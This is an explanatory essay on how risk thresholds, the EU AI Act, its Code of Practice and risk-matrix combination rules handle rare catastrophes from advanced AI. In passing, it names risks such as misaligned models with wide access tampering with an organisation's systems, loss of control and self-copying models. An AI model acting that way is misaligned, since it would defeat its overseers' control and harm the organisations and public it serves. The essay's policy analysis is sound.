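# How multi-factor risk thresholds treat rare catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI

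## What is a risk threshold, and what makes a catastrophe hard for one to handle?

A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk a regulator or an organisation will accept. If an activity exceeds the limit, someone has to add safeguards, wait or stop. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and AI developers adopted them more recently. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Some of those risks, such as a loss of human control over AI systems, have no precedent.

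Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered misalignment, which means roughly that a model works towards ends its developers would reject. It assessed the risk that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them in a way that makes "future significantly harmful outcomes" more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated this risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", and the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

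Whether the risk counts as low depends a good deal on what "significantly" means. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes Anthropic's definition of the risk as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned computations in its models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the factors behind it: the probability that a form of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic multiplies these together, so a small enough probability makes the product small even if the harm is enormous. A reader who counts any credible route to an irreversible disaster as significant could accept all of Anthropic's estimates and still disagree that the risk is low.

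The evaluation group METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model may do a large share of research work without making a catastrophe likely.

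### The basic vocabulary

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model that can explain how to make a lethal virus is a hazard, and the deaths in an outbreak would be the harm. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so calculation alone cannot determine it.

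Severity is the size of the harm. Analysts measure it in deaths, injuries or money, or they name an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Some schemes also consider whether the victim can recover. For example, the *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, describes four severity categories for injuries that depend partly on reversibility. Probability, or likelihood, can be estimated from past frequencies, models or expert judgement. Both severity and probability can be expressed as numbers, ranges or words, though words are easier to agree on but harder to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. The word "low" on its own would probably not meet that standard.

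Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people has an expected harm of ten deaths a year. So does a one-in-100-million chance each year of an event that kills a billion. Comparing risks by expected harm alone therefore treats these two as equal. Many regulators instead set several pairs of likelihood and severity, with a stricter limit on probability for larger harms.

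A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on when its most advanced models need stronger safeguards or must be held back. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, all such frameworks contain thresholds that the developer defines in advance. The thresholds differ in what they measure. Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" only for limits on estimated likelihood and severity, but the Seoul commitments also allow thresholds based on model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which a model operates. The wider sense is more useful for comparing approaches.

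### Four kinds of threshold

A composite threshold combines several dimensions of harm into one judgment about whether a risk is serious enough to act on. Besides severity and probability, the dimensions may include how long the harm lasts, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The threshold needs a rule for combining them, such as adding the scores, multiplying them, taking the highest or requiring all of them to be high. The main legal example is the EU AI Act's test for "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

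A probability-weighted threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Anyone applying such a limit needs a credible estimate of the harm's probability to compare with it.

A decision-maker using a worst-case threshold judges a technology by its worst possible outcome and gives little or no weight to that outcome's probability. This removes the need to estimate a frequency, but it makes the judgment depend heavily on which outcomes count as possible, and people can imagine a disastrous ending for almost any powerful technology.

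A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, used as a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks, mainly because developers can test what a model does more easily than they can predict how people will use it. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could make that judgement about capability without estimating the probability of an attack.

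### Three features that strain a threshold

Here, a rare catastrophe means a harm that is judged improbable in any given year, would be irreversible, and would affect a large share of a population. There are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, and years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were the same every year, even an annual probability of 26% would produce ten years of advanced AI without a catastrophe about one time in twenty, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. By the same arithmetic, engineers who wanted to confirm aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from the record alone would need about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. The assumption of a constant chance also fits AI poorly, because developers replace their models every few months.

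*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how nuclear analysts work backwards from an accident to its root causes and forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. They can then estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened from data on smaller failures that have. This works when the analysts know the chain of causes and have data on its links. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of historical data, failures that may be entirely new, and the difficulty of modelling how people and systems interact. The usual fallback is to ask experts for estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the proper use and limits of that method underexplored for frontier AI.

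Irreversibility causes a different problem, because nobody can correct the estimate or lower the limit after a catastrophe with no recovery. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline for organisations of every sort, lists historical information among the inputs to risk management and says improvement comes "through learning and experience". After an airline crash, for example, investigators can find the cause, and the next aircraft is safer. Expected losses also become less meaningful. An insurer can rely on them because many small losses, over many years, come out close to the average, but a loss with no recovery has no later years to balance it. Anthropic partly recognises the distinction between reversible and irreversible threats, since its *Risk Report* argues separately that the company would probably mitigate each kind.

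Harm can fall on people separately or all at once. If a million people each face an independent one-in-10,000 chance of dying from some cause this year, the expected number of deaths is 100, and there is about a 95% chance that the actual number will be between roughly 80 and 120. If instead a single event has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all million together, the expected number of deaths and each person's own risk are the same. But in 9,999 years out of 10,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining year there are no survivors to treat the injured, pay compensation or rebuild. A limit on individual risk or expected deaths treats both cases the same. A regulator who wants to treat them differently needs a criterion that accounts for the size of single events.

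Calling an AI catastrophe "rare" is a judgement, and some experts reject it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such view from inside a leading developer, where a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and over fifty years about 0.2%. Since everyone would die, this is also each person's annual risk of death from that cause. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and even the 0.2% figure is about twenty times that. If this researcher is anywhere near right, the main difficulty would be getting anyone to act on an ordinary limit, and the mathematics of very small probabilities would matter much less.

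### What traditional risk management expects

Safety engineers expect an organisation to set its risk threshold before it measures the risk. In the planning stage, the organisation sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept in terms of severity and likelihood. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad each outcome is, and compares the results with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds mitigations and reassesses the risk until it is tolerable. The order matters because people who already know the estimate and want to release the product can usually find a reason to accept the risk. Koessler and colleagues give protection against this kind of motivated reasoning as one argument for having risk thresholds.

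Frontier AI developers write their thresholds down in advance, but they also revise them. Between its previous report and the August 2026 one, Anthropic updated two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi thought the new research wording was fine. He was more worried about the biological weapons wording, which now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other routes. He concedes that a developer who could never loosen a rule would never write a strict one, but he thinks the bar for changing rules is too low, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

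In a literature review, Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds where an aviation or nuclear regulator would state a likelihood and a severity. Capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm. They often neglect outside conditions, such as who the likely attackers are, and they make safeguards harder to calibrate because nobody has tied the safeguards to a particular accident. They may still be a reasonable choice where no one can produce a trustworthy probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

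Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models, and these baselines change over time. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. Anthropic's report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which guards against this problem if the absolute estimate is reliable.

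That condition is why regulators ask for a safety margin, a gap between the assessed risk and the limit that allows for errors in the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. Anthropic's move to "low" looks like an informal safety margin. By thezvi's account, the company's arguments pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become more uncertain. The size of this margin is unknown because the ratings aren't numerical.

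It also matters who judges the risk. In US aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas an AI developer generally sets its own limit, estimates its own risk and compares the two. Outside review helps, but the developer can limit what reviewers see and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

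In traditional risk management, an organisation also adds up its separate risks and judges the total. Companies mostly judge each risk on its own in their frameworks and leave the total implicit. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with an annual probability of one in 1,000, could all pass a limit of one in 500, even though their combined probability is about one in 100. Those ten routes are easy to add because they share a unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI risks range from economic damage and mass casualties to manipulation and violations of rights, which have no obvious common scale. They also note that it remains unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

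## How does European law combine several dimensions of harm into one test?

The fullest composite threshold in European AI law appeared in a draft of the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament (2024) voted to amend the European Commission's proposal, and Amendment 167 defined a "significant risk" as one that is significant because of the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its ability to affect an individual, a plurality of persons or a particular group.

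Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Commission had proposed to treat every system on the list as "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Parliament wanted those duties to apply only if the system also posed a significant risk, as defined. A provider who thought its system fell short of that could send the authorities a reasoned notification, perhaps a single page, and start selling immediately. The authorities would have three months to object, and a provider who had misclassified its system could face a fine. The test would therefore mostly have served to exempt listed systems, and the provider, which had the most to gain from an exemption, would have applied it first.

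### Five dimensions without a combination rule

Parliament also defined "risk" by itself, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Probability and severity therefore count twice, first in measuring a risk and again in deciding whether it is significant. Parliament did not define intensity, but recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, mentions a high probability of affecting a group "with a low intensity over a long period of time". Intensity there seems to mean how strongly a harm affects people at any one moment. If so, intensity and duration already make up much of what most people mean by severity, and an assessor who scores all three will count a long-lasting harm more than once.

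The test does not specify a unit or period for probability, so two assessors who agree about the danger could give very different numbers. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per use sounds negligible, but with ten million uses a day it means about ten harms a day. The period also matters for a rare catastrophe, since a probability of 0.1% a year is about 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century.

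The definition leaves out reversibility. Duration is the closest factor it includes, but someone can recover fully from a ten-year illness, while a death that takes only a moment is permanent. Parliament did include reversibility among the criteria that the Commission would weigh when changing the Annex III list, but it specified that adverse outcomes for health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or democracy never count as easily reversible. This rule stops a provider from arguing that an injury will heal, but it also puts a broken wrist and human extinction in the same class.

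The definition joins the three possibilities for who is affected with "or" and doesn't rank them, so a risk to one person satisfies this part as well as a risk to a million. "A plurality of persons" could mean two people or eight billion, and no separate term covers everyone. An assessor may still give more weight to a harm that reaches a whole population, but the definition doesn't require it.

Parliament also gave no weights, scales or rule for combining the dimensions. Suppose an assessor scores a rare catastrophe from 1 to 5 on each dimension and gives it 1 for probability and 5 for everything else. The average is 4.2, which looks significant, but the catastrophe fails if the assessor requires at least a 3 on every dimension. Recital 32 favours the reading that counts such a catastrophe, since it says the combination could result in "a high severity but low probability to affect a natural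 person". However, that example concerns one person, and the recital adds that the result depends on the context. When Parliament set the standard for adding new uses to Annex III, it went back to comparing severity and probability alone.

### One attempt to supply a method

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, observed that Parliament had offered no way of combining these metrics, and proposed one. They start from a concrete scenario instead of a broad field of use. Their structure comes from climate research, where analysts break risk down into a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response (existing safeguards). The assessor lists the factors behind each of these and asks how they interact. In software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, biased training data does more damage if the system is opaque,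 and more still if the judge doesn't understand the software's limits.

The assessor then rates the scenario's likelihood and severity on five-level scales and uses a grid to convert the pair into one of four categories: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. A harm of the worst grade, "major", counts as only "limited" risk if its likelihood is below 20%. Limited risk is the category for chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is transparency. A 15% chance of a catastrophe that killed most of a country's population would fall into this category, and so would a one-in-a-billion chance, because the lowest likelihood band covers both. Some of this is a general fault of risk matrices, and Novelli and colleagues accept that another assessor might fill in a cell differently. But anyone who adopted the grid as printed would give very little protection against rare catastrophes.

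Next, the assessor checks whether the category is proportionate, using a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here *I* is how far the category's rules interfere with the value the AI system serves, such as public safety. *C* is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as privacy. *A* and *B* are the general weights of those two values. Each takes a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16, and the category is proportionate if *W* is from 1 to 4. In the reoffending example, *I* is 16 and the other three scores are 4, so *W* is 4 and the category just passes. If the assessor judges *C* to be one step lower, at 2, *W* becomes 8 and the category fails as too strict.

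The formula can also produce a result that no category in the Act is strict enough to satisfy. Suppose a ban (*I* = 16) would prevent a catastrophe, the assessor gives the highest score to both the importance and the weight of preventing it, and the system serves a value with a weight of 4. *W* is then 64/256, or 0.25, which means that even a ban, the Act's strictest category, is too lenient. In practice an assessor might never get this result, because *C* depends on the size of the risk in the scenario, and a low likelihood would already have reduced *C*.

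Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix numerical values for fundamental rights in advance, that attempts to rank those rights have failed, and that their model assumes the values can be measured on a common scale. They add that detailed scenarios could complicate the Act's procedures, discourage investment in the short run and lead national authorities to different results. They suggest that the Commission could reduce these problems by specifying the main risk factors for each field of use. Their method probably works best for its intended purpose of letting the operator of a particular system show that a broad category overstates the system's risk. Such an operator usually has a defined use and identifiable people to consider, whereas someone assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe from a general-purpose model has neither.

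### What the adopted Act kept

Negotiators dropped the definition of significant risk from the final *EU AI Act* (2024). They kept only the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which is the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Intensity, duration and reach no longer appear in the definitions, and the Act still doesn't explain how to combine probability and severity.

Article 6(3) still uses the words "significant risk of harm" but does not define them. A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no such risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The negotiators limited this exemption to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work. A listed system that profiles people is always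 high-risk. These conditions mostly concern what the software does, and a provider can apply them without estimating how likely or how lasting a harm would be. Article 6(3) therefore largely drops the composite judgement that Parliament had put there.

Most of the missing dimensions are in Article 7(2), which lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, its potential to affect many people or disproportionately affect one group, and how easy the outcome is to correct or reverse. The negotiators kept the rule that adverse effects on health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible, but removed the environment and democracy from it. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits, and it has no formula for weighing these factors. It applies the criteria to types of use, so a company doesn't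 have to assess its own product against them.

The test that matters most for rare catastrophes is the one for general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of businesses and users that build on a model. The word "significant" covers severity, while the general definition of risk and, more loosely, thephrase "reasonably foreseeable" cover probability. The test does not include duration or reversibility. Unlike Parliament's definition, it mentions society as a whole, but only as one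 of several things that a risk might harm, with no extra weight.

The European Union's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, including biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves. The largest-scale event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community. The list is open-ended, so a global catastrophe would qualify, but the recital itself gives providers no reason to treat a global catastrophe differently from one confined to a city.

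The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk, and postponed the high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), so the exemption in Article 6(3) won't make a practical difference to their providers for another year. The duties on general-purpose models already apply.

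### How the Code of Practice handles systemic risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, follows the same division. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it identify the systemic risks from a model, estimate each one, and then decide whether the risks are acceptable.

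At the identification stage, signatories list possible risks and analyse the characteristics of each. Three characteristics are "essential", and they repeat the conditions of Article 3(65). Another six are "contributing":

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks or chain reactions.
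- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

This comes much closer to describing a rare catastrophe than anything in the Act. But the drafters didn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts. They also treated damage that takes extraordinary effort to repair as equivalent to permanent damage. When in doubt, signatories should interpret the list in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk.

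Signatories must always include four risks, whatever the result of this analysis: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer who considers loss of control extremely unlikely still has to analyse it. This requirement is probably the Code's most useful protection against rare catastrophes. It names the risks in advance, so developers don't have to combine dimensions of harm to identify them. Any other kind of catastrophe is included only if it qualifies under the list of characteristics.

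Under Measure 3.4, signatories then estimate the probability and severity of each risk. An estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Signatories don't have to list irreversibility or duration separately, so those count only if the developer includes them in severity. Some formats also let an outsider check much more than others. A regulator who saw only the word "unlikely" couldn't tell whether it meant one in ten or one in ten million.

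Under Measure 4.1, developers decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using risk tiers, which are predefined levels of risk or capability that call for particular safeguards. Developers write their own tiers and must define them in terms of model capabilities, but may also include risk estimates or a model's behavioral tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a developer can use other criteria, unless the risk is one of the four named ones. The estimate of probability and severity still counts as evidence, but it doesn't have to set the limit. A developer could therefore rely on irreversibility when identifying a risk, then give it no separate weight when deciding whether to release the model.

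Signatories must also include a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. For example, a developer that sets a tier at 50% success on a test of planning laboratory work, and believes its tests may understate ability by up to ten percentage points, could act at 40%. The Code sets no minimum margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk. A developer could reasonably argue that an irreversible harm needs a wider margin because no one could correct the mistake afterwards, but the Code doesn't require it to make that argument.

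If the risks aren't acceptable, signatories must not go ahead until they have reduced them to an acceptable level. They might restrict access, withdraw the model or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. They have to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. This addresses the problem of several small risks adding up to a large one, although the Code has no method for adding them.

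Irreversibility has its clearest effect on how incidents are reported after they happen. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death. The criterion also narrows what counts as a "serious incident". Parliament's draft included any serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but Article 3(49) of the adopted Act requires the disruption to be irreversible as well, so a week-long power cut from which the grid fully recovered might not qualify under that heading.

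### Should the test stay open?

Lawyers call a standard open-textured if it leaves people to judge how it applies to new cases, and such a standard has several advantages here. The Act covers harms as different as unfair rejection for a job and a biological attack, and no single scale suits both. Fixed numbers also date quickly. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code expected the systemic-risk duties to cover about 5 to 15 providers, but in their statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. A developer can also avoid a numerical threshold more easily than a general duty to consider severe harm. And an open test at least allows an assessor to act on a severe but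 improbable harm, which a badly chosen formula could prevent.

The drawback is unpredictability, and the 2026 amendments are some evidence of it. When lawmakers narrowed the definition of "safety component", they explained that the old one was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it risked making too many systems high-risk. The Commission has also had to issue draft guidelines on the high-risk classification rules in Article 6, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Vagueness can also leave too few systems classified as high-risk, because the company makes the first assessment. If the test supports several answers, the company can choose a convenient one and defend it in good faith.

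For most harms, an open test becomes clearer with use, because incidents lead to decisions by authorities and courts, and companies learn from these roughly where the line is. A rare catastrophe produces no such decisions, so its treatment may be as uncertain after ten years as it was at the start. That seems a good reason to keep the general definition flexible but fix the treatment of a few named catastrophes. The Code does this only in part, since it requires developers to consider the four risks but lets each developer set its own tiers.

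### What the Commission can enforce

Much now depends on how closely the Commission examines those tiers. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, whose role the Omnibus expanded, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

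The Commission can order measures against a systemic risk before harm occurs, but only if an evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern". A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Evidence of a measured capability, such as a test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen, meets both standards more easily than an argument that an unprecedented disaster has a probability of one in 1,000.

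## What happens to a rare catastrophe when scores are combined?

Under Measure 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can rate a risk's probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high" without combining the two ratings. To rank that risk against others or compare it with a limit, someone has to choose a combination rule, which turns several scores into one verdict. The choice matters a great deal for rare catastrophes because they score very low on probability and very high on the other dimensions.

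### Six combination rules

Suppose an assessor scores a risk on *n* dimensions, from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and gives higher scores to worse risks. The usual rules are:

- Sum: *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ. Dividing by *n* gives the mean, which ranks risks in the same order. An assessor can also give some dimensions more weight.
- Product: *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ.
- Geometric mean: (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*). It ranks risks in the same order as the product but keeps the result on the original scale.
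- Highest score: max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ).
- All-must-pass: the risk counts only if every score reaches a set minimum. If the minimum is the same for every dimension, only the lowest score matters.
- Risk matrix: a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Its designer assigns each cell a category, often a colour from green to red.

The rules differ mainly in how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. In a sum, a point gained on one dimension cancels a point lost on another. In a product, raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the total, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter, so a very low score lowers the total more than it would in a sum. The highest-score rule triggers action when any dimension scores high enough, whereas the all-must-pass rule, which many legal and company checklists use, requires every dimension to do so.

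### The same three risks under each rule

Take a probability scale that gives 1 to anything below 0.1% a year, 2 from 0.1%, 3 from 1%, 4 from 10% and 5 from 50%. The severity scale gives 1 for no deaths, 2 from one death, 3 from 10, 4 from 100 and 5 from 1,000. Here are three risks scored on both:

| | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Probability score | Severity score |
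|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1, a frequent accident | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk 2, a major disaster | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Risk 3, a rare catastrophe | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 | 5 |

Combining the two scores gives these results:

| Rule | Frequent accident | Major disaster | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Product | 15 | 15 | 5 |
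| Geometric mean | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest score (all-must-pass) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The catastrophe has 20,000 times the expected deaths of the accident, yet it ranks last under every rule except taking the highest score, under which all three risks tie. A regulator who acted only on risks whose scores multiply to 10 or more would address the accident and the disaster and ignore the catastrophe.

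Suppose the regulator tries to correct this by also scoring duration, reach and irreversibility. The accident gets 2, 2 and 3, the disaster gets 3, 3 and 4, and the catastrophe gets 5 for each. The means of all five scores are 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2, so the catastrophe now comes first. The geometric means are 2.8, 3.5 and 3.6, which keeps the same order but puts the catastrophe only just ahead of the disaster. All-must-pass still puts the catastrophe last, because its lowest score is 1.

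The mean gets the order right partly by luck. If the catastrophe's probability were one in a trillion instead of one in 10,000, it would still score 1 for probability and still average 4.2, but its expected deaths would be 0.001 a year, or one five-thousandth of the accident's. The catastrophe ranks first by expected deaths only if its annual probability is above one in ten million, and the five scores don't show whether it is. A regulator who acted on every mean above 4 would have to act on any imaginable apocalypse, however unlikely, but not on the disaster, which averages 3.6.

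A composite can therefore rate a rare catastrophe far too low or far too high, depending on which dimensions it includes. Expected deaths are not the only reasonable yardstick, but someone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm would object even more strongly to the two-score ranking, and someone who distrusts tiny probabilities would object more strongly to the five-score ranking.

### Adding logarithms

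There is a simple way to restore the order. The base-10 logarithm of a number counts its factors of ten, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of one in 1,000 is −3. Multiplying two numbers is the same as adding their logarithms:

log₁₀(probability × deaths) = log₁₀(probability) + log₁₀(deaths)

This gives about 0.7 for the accident (−0.3 + 1), 2 for the disaster (−2 + 4), and 5 for the catastrophe (−4 + 9). Each extra point means ten times as many expected deaths. At one chance in a trillion, the catastrophe would score −3 (−12 + 9), well below the accident.

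The five-level scales are close to logarithmic, because most of their steps stand for a factor of ten. If the severity scale continued in steps of ten, the disaster would score 6 and the catastrophe 11. Adding the probability scores would then give 8, 9 and 12, which is the right order. Multiplying them would give 15, 18 and 11, with the catastrophe still last. People often multiply scores because they have learned that risk is probability times severity, but that formula applies to the quantities themselves. When scores count factors of ten, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

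Logarithms don't make the probability easier to estimate. If an expert is wrong by a factor of 100, the total is wrong by 2 points. But at least a larger error changes the total more, whereas on the five-level scale the same error might leave the score unchanged or move it by a whole level.

### Four causes of the errors

The top severity band has no upper limit. An explosion that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills a billion both score 5, even though the pandemic kills a million times as many people. When the two scores are added, this fault alone is enough to rank the catastrophe last.

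The bottom probability band has no lower limit either. One in 10,000 and one in a trillion both score 1, although they differ by a factor of 100 million, so the five-score mean stays at 4.2 as the catastrophe becomes less likely. The grid that Novelli and colleagues proposed has the same fault, with an even wider bottom band.

Another cause is doing arithmetic on ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 3, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse, so the labels 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 would preserve the order just as well as 1 to 5. With those labels, the products of probability and severity are 45 for the accident, 243 for the disaster and 81 for the catastrophe. The catastrophe moves from last place to second only because the labels changed.

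Finally, averaging correlated scores counts the same fact several times. An event that kills a billion people has wide reach, and death is permanent, so a high severity score almost guarantees high scores for reach, duration and irreversibility. Four of the five scores then mostly measure the size of the event, and probability has only a fifth of the weight. Moving a risk from the lowest probability band to the highest raises its mean by 0.8, while moving it from the mildest outcome to the worst can raise it by 3.2. An assessor may want severity to count four times as much as probability, but should choose that weighting deliberately.

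### Cox's results on risk matrices

A matrix avoids explicit arithmetic, since its designer can put any category in any cell, but it still has the first two faults. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined the mathematics of matrices. It observed that organisations used them in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, with little rigorous research on whether they improved decisions.

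Cox assumed that probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1 and that the true size of a risk is their product. No matrix can match that ranking completely, because lines of equal risk are curves and the borders between cells are straight. He therefore looked for the minimum that a sensible matrix should achieve. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, gives three requirements:

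- Weak consistency: every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- Betweenness: if probability and consequence both rise, a risk can't pass from the bottom category to the top without going through one in the middle.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same category, at least at the two extremes.

Together, these conditions mean that every cell in the row for the lowest probability and the column for the lowest consequence must be in the bottom category. No cell in the next row or column can be in the top category. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the only arrangement that works has five green cells, three yellow and one red.

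A catastrophe in the lowest probability band therefore gets the lowest rating, however many people it would kill, because the band reaches down to zero. Even in the cell for the worst consequences, some risks are so improbable that they are smaller than some trivial risks in the opposite corner. Colouring that cell red would make these negligible risks red too, but colouring it green makes a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion deaths green. This part of the result would not hold if the lowest band stopped at, say, one in a million, because a severe enough harm in that band would then always be a large risk.

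Even a matrix that meets all three requirements can misrank risks in neighbouring categories. In the three-by-three version, with cell borders at one third and two thirds, a risk with probability 0.3 and consequence 0.95 is green, with a size (probability times consequence) of 0.285. A risk with 0.35 on both axes is yellow, with a size of about 0.12, less than half that of the green risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a more practical example from Cox, in which a matrix from a US military standard inverts the ranking of two fuel-leak hazards.

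Cox's best-known finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless", meaning less accurate than a random ranking, when probability and consequence are negatively correlated. The three example risks fit this pattern because the deadlier ones are less likely. Multiplying their scores ties the accident with the disaster and gets both comparisons with the catastrophe wrong, while tossing a coin for each comparison would get half of them right on average. Large disasters are usually rarer than small ones, so the pattern is not unusual, but the finding does not extend to every list of risks.

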